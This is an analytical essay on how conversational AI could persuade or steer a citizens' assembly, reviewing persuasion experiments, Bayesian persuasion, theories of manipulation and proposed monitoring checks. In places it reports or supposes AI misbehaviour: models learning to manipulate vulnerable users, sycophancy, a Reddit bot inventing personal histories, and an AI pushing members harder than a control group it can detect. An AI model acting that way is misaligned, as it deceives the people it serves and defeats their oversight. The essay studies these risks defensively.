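Most experiments measure opinions within minutes of the conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK and surveyed some participants again a month later. Between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained.

A score for one policy can also miss a change in someone's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After a chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Ratings barely changed after conversations with a neutral chatbot. Teng and colleagues think participants did not notice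 the influence, because they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but that is indirect evidence. The sample was also small and young, with an average age of 23.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a broader kind of change. In an experiment with 400 participants, dialogue with an AI increased intellectual humility, roughly a readiness to accept that one might be wrong, relative to a control group. The difference was just as large 14 days later. This change may be good, but a question about lotteries would not detect it. A member could keep all her opinions about the ageing plan and still become more willing to defer to the AI whenever it disagrees with her.

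Averages can also hide movement. If half the assembly moved up ten points and half moved down ten, the average effect would be zero, even though the AI had split the assembly. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that chatbots tend to convince moderates, while people with more extreme views may become more entrenched.

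### AI against expert human persuaders

An effect of 12 points means little unless we know what a good human speaker could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that tested this, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, people discussed one of ten British policies by text, usually for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

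The researchers gave the human persuaders a lot of help. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top 10 percent to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid research time. The best persuaders in these groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
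|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points on average. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments and, after allowing for chance, found none who beat the AI's average.

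Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 54 percent more checkable claims. Their effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they had been 6.0 points behind before coaching and were 4.1 points behind after it. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling three experiments.)

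The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. This shows that the AI can influence what people do as well as how they answer on a scale, though donating part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than choosing how a country will age.

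The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. An assembly that voted straight after its last session with the AI would therefore be voting when the AI's influence was near its peak.

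### Slowing the AI to human speed

The elite debaters averaged about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models in the second experiment write messages about as short as the debaters' and reply about as slowly. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target daily to bring the overall average close to the debaters'. The AI averaged 55 words per message, with a delay of 92 seconds.

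The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. A likely explanation is that the AI made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Boredom doesn't explain the drop, because people stayed in these conversations for as many turns as before. People's ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points, while ratings of how well it understood them fell by about seven. Across the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

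In conversations of six or seven turns, the unrestricted AI made nearly six claims per message and the slowed one made about two. A member can question two claims before the conversation moves on, but six would be hard to question, especially in a block of text that takes over a minute to read. So a pace that people can keep up with, which the assembly would want anyway, may also leave them freer to form their own views.

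But the slowed AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, with an effect of nearly ten points, and every member could talk to it all day. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. A cap on each message also doesn't limit the total number of claims. At two claims per message and 92 seconds between messages, the AI could still make 37 claims in about half an hour. Nobody has tested whether the same claims would persuade people less when spread over a longer conversation.

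Shortening an AI's messages may not make them much less persuasive if the AI keeps its best evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue people out of conspiracy theories they believed. Telling the AI to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive roughly halved the length of its replies but did not make it noticeably less persuasive. Telling it to persuade without facts or reasoning made it substantially less persuasive. Only 137 people talked to the brief version, so the study could have detected a large loss of persuasiveness but not a small one. The assembly should probably limit both the number of words and the number of claims in each message. Developers need word limits for a similar reason, to stop AI critics from winning by length.

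### Better words instead of more words

A superintelligence might be able to persuade a particular member with only two claims if it could tell which would matter most to them. Current models can already do a little of this. In one of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had one model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and a second model predict which would persuade the person most. Sending the predicted best reply increased the effect of open-source models by 2.3 points. The gain for leading commercial models was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their possible replies were more alike. The chosen replies also contained slightly more claims, so the gains can't be credited entirely to better wording.

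A rough calculation shows how this could grow. Suppose the persuasiveness of possible replies follows a bell curve, and a system can rank them perfectly. The best of 12 replies would then be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9, roughly three times as far, without being any longer. Real predictions are imperfect, and there may be a limit to how far any wording can move people, so the true gain could be much smaller.

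Other results from 2025 point to modest gains. Giving models information about the person added less than one point on average. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, less than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently after the initial stage. These figures describe how models improved up to early 2025, so we can't use them to predict what a system far better than people at nearly everything could do with 50 words. We can't predict that from the success of the speed limit either, because it involved models whose main advantage was quantity.

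### Whether persuasive models are less accurate

A stream of claims could leave members better informed if the claims were true. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after checking that its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent as accurate overall. But the most persuasive instruction, which told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78 percent with the others. For GPT-4.5, the shares were 56 and 70 percent in one experiment, and 72 and 82 percent in another.

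The researchers also picked out the combinations of model, instruction and training that persuaded people most. These produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. So a person talking to the most persuasive AI would hear six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

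When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people any better, so falsehood doesn't seem to have made these models persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. One training method made models about five points more accurate without reducing their persuasiveness, so an assembly may not have to choose between an accurate AI and a convincing one.

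Members would not be good at catching the errors themselves. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. Accuracy also varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders, so the organisers could test several models and choose an accurate one. The 90-second delay would also give software time to check each claim against the plan and outside records before a member sees it. This would remove false statements but might barely reduce the AI's influence, since accurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as inaccurate ones.

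### Why the effects have not shown up outside

Even if AI can outdo champion debaters, nobody has seen it swing an election. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterms and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it on the Republican side, yet Republicans underperformed their polls. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7 percent replied. Of those, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters contacted.

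The reply rate is the more useful evidence, because an advertisement is not a conversation and so many things affect elections that a moderate effect of AI could easily be invisible in the results. Tadepalli explains that participants in a study have already agreed to listen, whereas a canvasser first has to persuade people to do so. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that attention is harder to get than agreement. He cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That is cheaper, but not by enough to transform campaigning.

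In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for Forethought, Linch (2026) estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability is somewhere between a typical person's and a typical professional's. This estimate covers much more than conversation, including building relationships and spreading new ideologies. Linch gives the lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments, but admits moderate uncertainty. Linch also criticises the donation study for its tiny stakes.

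*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared the two situations in one experiment, which gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot slipped in arguments against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the subject.

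The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, support shifted by about one and 21 percentage points, respectively. Four in ten people in the hidden-argument group never encountered the arguments, even after the researchers added features to the chatbot to encourage talk about the economy. This only partly explains the small effect. The researchers estimate that people who did receive the arguments moved by just 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a full discussion. People also rated the chatbot as somewhat more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder might lose customers.

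### Why the assembly is closer to the laboratory

None of these obstacles would protect the assembly much. Members have agreed to take part and have set aside time to talk with the AI about exactly the questions they will vote on, so it never has to find an opening or compete for their attention. They also can't easily switch to a rival AI if it seems pushy. The open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment is therefore a much better guide to their situation than the eight weeks of hidden arguments.

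Linch describes an episode that supports this comparison. Researchers in Zurich secretly let an AI post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Its accounts appear to have changed more minds than about 98 percent of the forum's users, partly by inventing personal histories. The experiment took place outside a laboratory, but the people on the forum had asked for arguments, as the assembly's members will.

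Knowing that they are talking to an AI may make members easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their views more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind. People may argue harder over births or pensions than over exercise. Still, the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments did not know what they were talking to, so those results could understate how far an AI would move an assembly that knows it is talking to one.

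Warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them could limit its influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that developers or users can instruct a model to persuade, and that it may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the change in opinion by about 48 percent without significantly reducing trust in AI. This is more encouraging than the research on biased writing assistants, where warnings failed. People may find it easier to resist something they recognize as an argument than a suggestion for their next sentence. Orchinik and Rand leave open whether the warning would also make people resist accurate information they would be better off accepting.

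Assembly members could also be harder to persuade than the people in the experiments, because they hear from critics and one another and know the decision will affect their own families. However, they may talk with the AI every week for months, and nobody has measured the cumulative effect of repeated, openly persuasive conversations. The laboratory figures are the best starting point available, but the assembly will need to measure how much the AI changes its own members' views.

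### A monitoring plan for the assembly

The organisers could proceed like this:

1. Before members read the plan or meet the AI, they rate each main proposal from 0 to 100. They also rate some broader statements, such as "It is wrong to let anyone die of old age if we can prevent it", to reveal changes in values.
2. The organisers draw another 1,000 people by lot. All of them read the same facts and hear the same human experts, but a random half also talk with the AI.
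3. Everyone who talks with the AI gets the warning first. In live conversation, the AI may send about 50 words and two claims at a time, with 90 seconds between messages. Longer explanations go into documents that people read at their own pace.
4. Everyone answers the same questions again on the day of their last conversation and a month later. The assembly votes after the second measurement.
5. Before any of this begins, the organisers publish the size of shift that will trigger a review.

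The extra 1,000 people are there because the assembly is too small to study itself, and any members kept from the AI might vote with less understanding of the plan. Suppose the amount by which people's answers change has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the organisers review any difference of more than five points between the groups:

| People in each group | Margin of error | Chance of a review if the AI has no effect | Chance of missing a true shift of eight points |
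|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 8 points | 21% | 23% |
| 500 | about 2.5 points | less than 0.01% | about 1% |

The five-point limit is a judgement, but a reasonable place to start. It is about as far as an ordinary member of the public moved people's views in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and well below what a champion debater achieved. The organisers should set the limit before they know the result, because afterwards those who like the result will be tempted to call the shift small. They should also compare the spread of answers in the two groups, in case the AI has pushed people in opposite directions. Small shifts can also add up across questions. If the AI prefers a faster programme and moves people three points towards it on each of 20 questions, no single question would trigger a review, so a second, lower limit should apply to the average movement towards whatever the AI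 recommends.

Some of the influence would fade during the month's wait. If a ten-point shift faded as it did in the 2025 experiments, about four points would remain at the vote. But people also forget true things, so members should have the facts in writing when they answer again. If their views return to where they started even with those facts, the conversation itself, rather than the facts, probably caused much of the shift.

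A large shift in members' views should lead to a review rather than automatically disqualify those views, because the members may have changed their minds for good reasons. Reviewers can check the AI's claims, read a sample of the conversations, and ask people why they changed their minds. They can also have the AI argue the other side to a new group, much as the debaters swap sides on questions of value.

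Caps and warnings can fail against a system that chooses its words well enough, but the comparison would still show how far people's views moved, whatever the cause. The comparison would be harder to trust if the AI could tell the 1,000 people from the members, because it could then hold back with the first group and push harder with the second. The organisers should give both groups the same interface and hide from the AI who has a vote. If the members' views then move much further than those of the people in the trial who talked with the AI, the reviewers should read the members' transcripts first.

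## Telling help from steering when every statement is true

The monitoring plan can show how far the AI has moved members' views, but not whether it was helping or steering them. The AI helps when it persuades members with reasons or information they can inspect, and steers when it changes their views by means they have not seen or would not accept. Fact-checking can't separate the two, because an AI that says only true things still chooses which ones to tell people.

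### How honest tests can double approval

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how much this choice can be worth. Its example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation for a judge, but the same numbers apply to the ageing plan. Suppose members initially think the plan is 30 percent likely to be good, and will approve it only if that rises to at least 50 percent. The AI doesn't yet know whether the plan is good, but wants it approved either way. It designs the tests but has to report every result truthfully, and members know how the tests work.

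Imagine 1,000 plans like this one, of which 300 are good and 700 are bad:

1. The AI designs a test that every good plan passes. That gives 300 passes.
2. It makes the test lax enough for bad plans to pass three times in seven. That gives another 300 passes.
3. Half of the 600 plans that pass are good, so a pass raises the probability that a plan is good to exactly 50 percent, and members approve it.
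4. The 400 plans that fail are all bad, and members reject them.

In symbols,

P(good | pass) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The AI wins approval 60 percent of the time. With a fully informative test, which every good plan passes and every bad plan fails, it would win approval only 30 percent of the time.

No honest test could get the AI approval more than 60 percent of the time. A rational person's belief after a test must on average equal her belief before it, since otherwise she should already have changed her mind. If members approve with probability *A*, and their belief is at least 0.5 whenever they approve, then 0.5 × *A* can't exceed their initial belief of 0.3, so *A* can't exceed 0.6.

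Members reason correctly, but the test doesn't make them right more often. With it, they are right about 700 of the 1,000 plans, because they approve the 300 good ones and reject 400 of the 700 bad ones. Without it, they would reject all 1,000 and still be right about 700.

A stricter standard would protect members better. If they demanded 90 percent certainty, the AI could win approval at most a third of the time (0.3 / 0.9), and only a tenth of the plans they approved would be bad. But if even the best available tests are imperfect, a strict standard also makes members reject more good plans.

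The AI might propose a three-year trial in healthy 50-year-olds. A good treatment would pass, but so would many that cause cancer after 15 years, and every figure in the trial report could still be accurate.

Unlike the judge, real members probably wouldn't know how often a bad plan passes. If they took any pass as proof, a test that every plan passes would win approval every time. Tadepalli raises a more basic difficulty in *Bayesian persuasion*: the model requires a list of every possible state of the world, which nobody could write in most real cases. The model also assumes that the AI has no inside knowledge when it picks the test. A superintelligence might predict the results, and its choice of test would then be a clue, if members were shrewd enough to read it.

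### Letting people or a rival choose the tests

If members choose the test, they can pick the most informative one. With a perfect test, they approve 30 percent of the time and are never wrong. With an imperfect test that passes 95 percent of good plans and 5 percent of bad ones, they approve 32 percent of the time, and 95 percent of their decisions are still right. But they have to know which tests are possible, and a large capability gap makes that difficult.

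A rival AI that wants the plan rejected could also choose tests for members. On its own, it would run none, because members already lean towards rejection. But Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) prove in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* that if both sides can run any test, the only stable outcome is that members learn the whole truth. If the lax test has left members at 50 percent, the rival gains by testing further, since any bad news leads to rejection. If members are at 20 percent, the AI that wants approval gains by testing further, since they would otherwise reject the plan. Neither side can erase what the other has found, so one of them always has a reason to continue until members are certain.

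Rivals reveal less when they share an interest. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer both want to keep the CIA's interrogation methods from terrorists, so both have a reason to hold back evidence about how the CIA got a confession. Two AI systems, especially copies of the same model, might similarly avoid discussing how much power the ageing plan gives to AI companies.

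Rivals must also be able to test each other's claims. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011) gives an example of two drug companies that can each test only their own drug. Each drug has a 20 percent chance of working well. Half of the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work. If neither company publishes its results, each sells to 25 percent of customers. If only one publishes, its share falls to 20 percent and its rival's rises to 40. If both publish, each gets 34 percent, but each does better by staying silent whatever the other does. Full disclosure becomes stable once each company can test the other's drug too. An assembly comparing two ageing plans should therefore let each plan's author test the other plan.

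The theory assumes that nobody can bury a rival's findings under useless messages, but that would be easy in a plan of many thousands of pages. An experiment with human players supports a weaker conclusion. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that two competing senders who took turns revealed more than a single sender did, and the receiver earned more, but the senders did not reveal everything.

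Members could also ask several AI systems to each commit to a set of tests, and then choose which system to consult. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) proves that the person choosing gets the full benefit of the information, provided the advisers are at least slightly unsure of one another's preferences. Members would still have to be able to recognise a good set of tests.

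Debaters have a similar freedom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, debaters can choose what else the judge comes to believe.

### Four accounts of manipulation

In these examples, the AI changes only what members believe about the plan. Help is harder to tell from steering when the AI changes what they want. Suppose most members favour a lottery for the treatment. The AI gives them a two-hour lesson on the last years of life, with recordings of people in their late eighties and their families. Everything in it is true, and afterwards most members want to treat the oldest first. The AI had also prepared, but never mentioned, an equally truthful lesson about parents who fall ill at 40, which it predicted would strengthen support for the lottery.

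Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and their accounts lead to different verdicts on this lesson. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat manipulation as essentially hidden influence. Members saw the lesson but not how the AI chose it, so on this account the AI probably manipulated them. If the AI had announced that it was picking the lesson most likely to favour the oldest, this would not count as manipulation, even if the lesson influenced members just as much. The account also risks counting ordinary teaching as manipulation, since good teachers rarely explain why they chose one example over another.

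Another common view is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, as a subliminal image might. By this standard the lesson isn't manipulative, because members listened, thought about it and could have argued back. But the lax test isn't manipulative either, since it worked on people who reasoned perfectly. Moti Gorin argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) that manipulators don't always threaten rationality, because they can get their way by offering people good reasons.

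Other philosophers look for a weakness that the influencer exploits, such as tiredness, fear, or the tendency to care more about one named person than about a thousand strangers. The recordings may have worked this way. But a member could reply that they showed her something she couldn't see from the statistics. To decide who is right, we would need to know how strongly she ought to respond to one old man's story, which is close to the question the assembly is trying to settle.

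On the fourth account, influence is manipulative if the person would reject it once she saw how it worked. The organisers could show members both lessons, along with the AI's predictions and the reason for its choice, then ask whether they still accept how they came to change their minds. This account suits the assembly best because the organisers can act on it. But the lesson may have changed the standards by which members judge it. Asking them beforehand would avoid this problem, but people often refuse experiences that they would later be glad of.

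Before the lesson, the organisers can ask members whether they would accept one that the AI had picked to move them in a particular direction. Afterwards, they can ask whether members accept the one they were given. If members object both times, the AI was steering them. If they accept it both times, there is little to complain about. If the answers differ, someone has to decide which one counts.

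### Which wants the AI should serve

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this conflict between earlier and later selves mathematically. Standard methods assume that people's wants are fixed, but the paper's model lets them change over time, partly in response to what the AI does.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, so the first one is worth −100 to him. But it makes him a believer, and he then values each further one at +100. If the AI adds up his satisfaction at each moment, the total is zero after the second theory and positive from the third onward. Bob ends up satisfied, though his earlier self would have hated the result.

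Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have and find a flaw in each. Five of them matter most here. Consider a member who now wants to die at about 90, but who would want to live to 300 after a year of conversations with the AI:

| Whose wants the AI serves | What it might do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | Change her early on, if that makes her easier to satisfy later | It treats her as it treated Bob |
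| Hers at the end | Anything that leaves her satisfied when she looks back | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Hers at the start | Help her die at 90 and discourage second thoughts | She can't benefit from changing her mind |
| Those of an idealised version of her | Act on what that version would want | Someone has to choose the idealisation |
| Those that all her possible selves share | Act only if none of them would prefer it to do nothing | It may never be able to act |

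An AI that serves her original wants may still influence what she wants. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant encourages him to become one, and he finds that he hates the life. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it is still serving his original ambition.

Mathematics can't settle which objective is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence can seem desirable if we keep the numbers in Bob's example and change only the story. He might, for instance, dread exercise at first and come to love it. So picking an objective is a value judgement about which of a person's selves should count. An AI that does nothing isn't neutral either, because it leaves the member's wants to be changed by illness, friends and advertising.

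Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another through changes in what they want without a theory of which self's wants should count. The assembly could treat that choice as another value question and settle it before the AI starts teaching. For example, members might agree that a new want counts once someone has held it for a month without talking to the AI.

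### Flattery and handing over judgement

RLHF trains a model on people's ratings of answers they have just read. Carroll and colleagues compare this to serving the wants people end up with. RLHF can reward a model for winning raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out information. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, although OpenAI's own rules prohibited this. The company withdrew the update within days.

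A model may also learn to flatter or mislead only some people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. In the assembly, 2 percent would be two members, too few to change an average noticeably.

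Flattery was common in the models of 2025. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers about a personal conflict made people surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

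An AI could flatter members without saying anything false, by telling each one what is good about her view and leaving out what is good about everyone else's. After weeks of this, members would probably find it harder to compromise.

Some people go further and let a chatbot judge for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to disempower the user, for example because Claude wrote a complete message about a personal matter and the user apparently sent it word for word. Such conversations were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle, and became more common over time. Users rated them more highly than other conversations, so an assembly couldn't rely on satisfaction surveys to detect the problem.

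If one in every 1,000 conversations is a severe case, an assembly of 100 members who each have 50 conversations would see about five. The number could be higher, because the assembly's conversations would often be about values, and a member overwhelmed by thousands of pages might well ask the AI how to vote. Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, so current rates may differ.

### What developers ask of their models

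On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

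*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's main passage on telling help from steering. OpenAI wants a model to consider how people might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had more time to think. The model may suggest to an angry user that he could regret sending an email, but it may not act as if he has already made the decision it predicts. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment".

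Mowshowitz records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In a later version, OpenAI asked models to avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda. Read strictly, the 2024 default would rule out any lesson meant to change members' minds. The current rules would allow the AI to teach the lesson on old age, but not to act as though members had already come to favor treating the oldest first.

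Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals with selective truth more directly. It defines deception to include false impressions that Claude creates on purpose through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude may influence beliefs through evidence, demonstrations and good arguments, but may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should suspect that something has gone wrong. Anthropic also wants Claude to help people think well by their own standards, and to encourage only the kinds of reliance they would endorse on reflection.

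These rules would forbid a lot of steering, but they don't settle whether the AI should have given the lesson on old age alone. The recordings were accurate, but whether they were relevant depends on how much an old person's fear of death should count against a 40-year-old's lost years, which is what members disagree about. "On reflection" could mean before the lesson or after it. Developers can't ban the AI from selecting what to include, because any explanation short enough to follow leaves out nearly everything. No member can check whether the AI would have been comfortable disclosing its choice.

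Written rules also have to work in practice. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new rules, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a month after the new rules, argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is still a proposal, but it could reduce the problem, since an AI only slightly better than people at predicting their reactions could not choose its lessons so precisely.

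### Checks that don't depend on the AI's motives

The organisers can't read the AI's motives, but they can check for selective use of facts. One way is to have a second AI, from a different developer, explain each chapter using the same records but without seeing the first explanation. Staff then list the important facts that appear in only one of the two. If the second AI starts with the risk of late cancers and the first never mentions it, members know to ask about it.

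The organisers can also reverse the order of the lessons for half of the members, so that one half starts with the lesson on old age and the other with the one on young parents. If the two halves end up wanting different things, the order probably influenced them, and they should discuss both lessons together before voting. If they end up wanting the same things, the AI could still have steered them, because both lessons might favour the same conclusion.

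The organisers can have separate groups of people from outside the assembly learn from different AI systems, then compare the groups' answers. With four systems and 250 people per group, a gap of about nine percentage points between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. If 70 percent of one group want to treat the oldest first, compared with 50 percent of another, the organisers can conclude that at least one of the systems is influencing the answer, even if they don't know why. They can conclude less from agreement between the groups, because the systems may have learned the same bias from similar training data.

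The AI should also disclose what it left out, including the strongest facts against its recommendation, the lessons it prepared but didn't give, and the tests it considered but didn't propose. A rival should check this list, since the AI could leave it incomplete. The organisers can then show the missing items to people outside the assembly who have already heard the explanation. If these people's support for the plan drops from 60 to 45 percent, the explanation left out something that mattered to them, even if every sentence in it was true.

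Members should ask how often a bad plan would pass each test. But knowing the answer may not be enough to protect them. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, people know that bad plans pass three times in seven, and they still approve the plan 60 percent of the time. So members also need the power to order a stricter test and to postpone the vote until they have the result.

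## Keeping human decisions in time with faster systems

Postponing a vote protects members only if nothing significant happens before they vote. Once the ageing programme starts, new questions will keep coming up, such as whether to change a dose, treat visitors from abroad or drop patients who miss appointments. Suppose 400 decisions arise each year and the assembly needs about six weeks for each, so it can settle only eight. It then has to delegate the other 392 (98 percent), group them under a single ruling, postpone them, or leave them to whatever default the system applies.

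Ten assemblies working in parallel would settle only 80 of the year's 400 decisions. Grouping the decisions would help more, but each of an assembly's eight rulings would have to cover 50 cases. If one assembly settled eight decisions and postponed the rest, it would need another 49 years to clear that one year's backlog. The most likely outcome is that defaults stand, because they take effect without a vote.

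### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a reason to expect such a mismatch. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, but they estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. AI's growth adds little to the total while AI does a small share of research, but once that share rivals the human one, total effort would grow far faster. They expect this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

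They illustrate the effect on decisions by replaying history from 1925 at ten times the speed. In this version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If people's thinking sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. But people and institutions would stay slow, as if everyone lived through a century of normal progress while awake for an hour and 40 minutes a day.

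The acceleration would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to be greatest in fields such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller where research needs slow experiments, as in drug development. A superintelligence might design a thousand ageing treatments in a week, but unless it could simulate a human body accurately enough, it would still have to wait 15 years to learn whether one causes cancer after that long. The assembly may therefore have more time to decide about the treatment than about prices or pensions, which need no trial.

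People must make some choices before a superintelligence can help with them. If a small group used less advanced AI to seize a country, it would also control the later system that might have restored the balance of power. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and early rules tend to persist. For example, the last significant agreement on outer space has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

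Other bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two rival countries might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. Once one country had won, it would have no reason to share. The assembly should likewise decide who may own the treatment, and what they may charge, before any company has one that works. It can wait to design the clinics until better AI is available.

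### Slowing down while people deliberate

The most direct way to give people more time is to slow AI development. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading country could build a large enough lead to slow down during the fastest period, and that mandatory safety tests before release would also reduce the peak speed. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend a much longer delay. Their scenario, *AI 2040*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes what they think should happen, not what they predict. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

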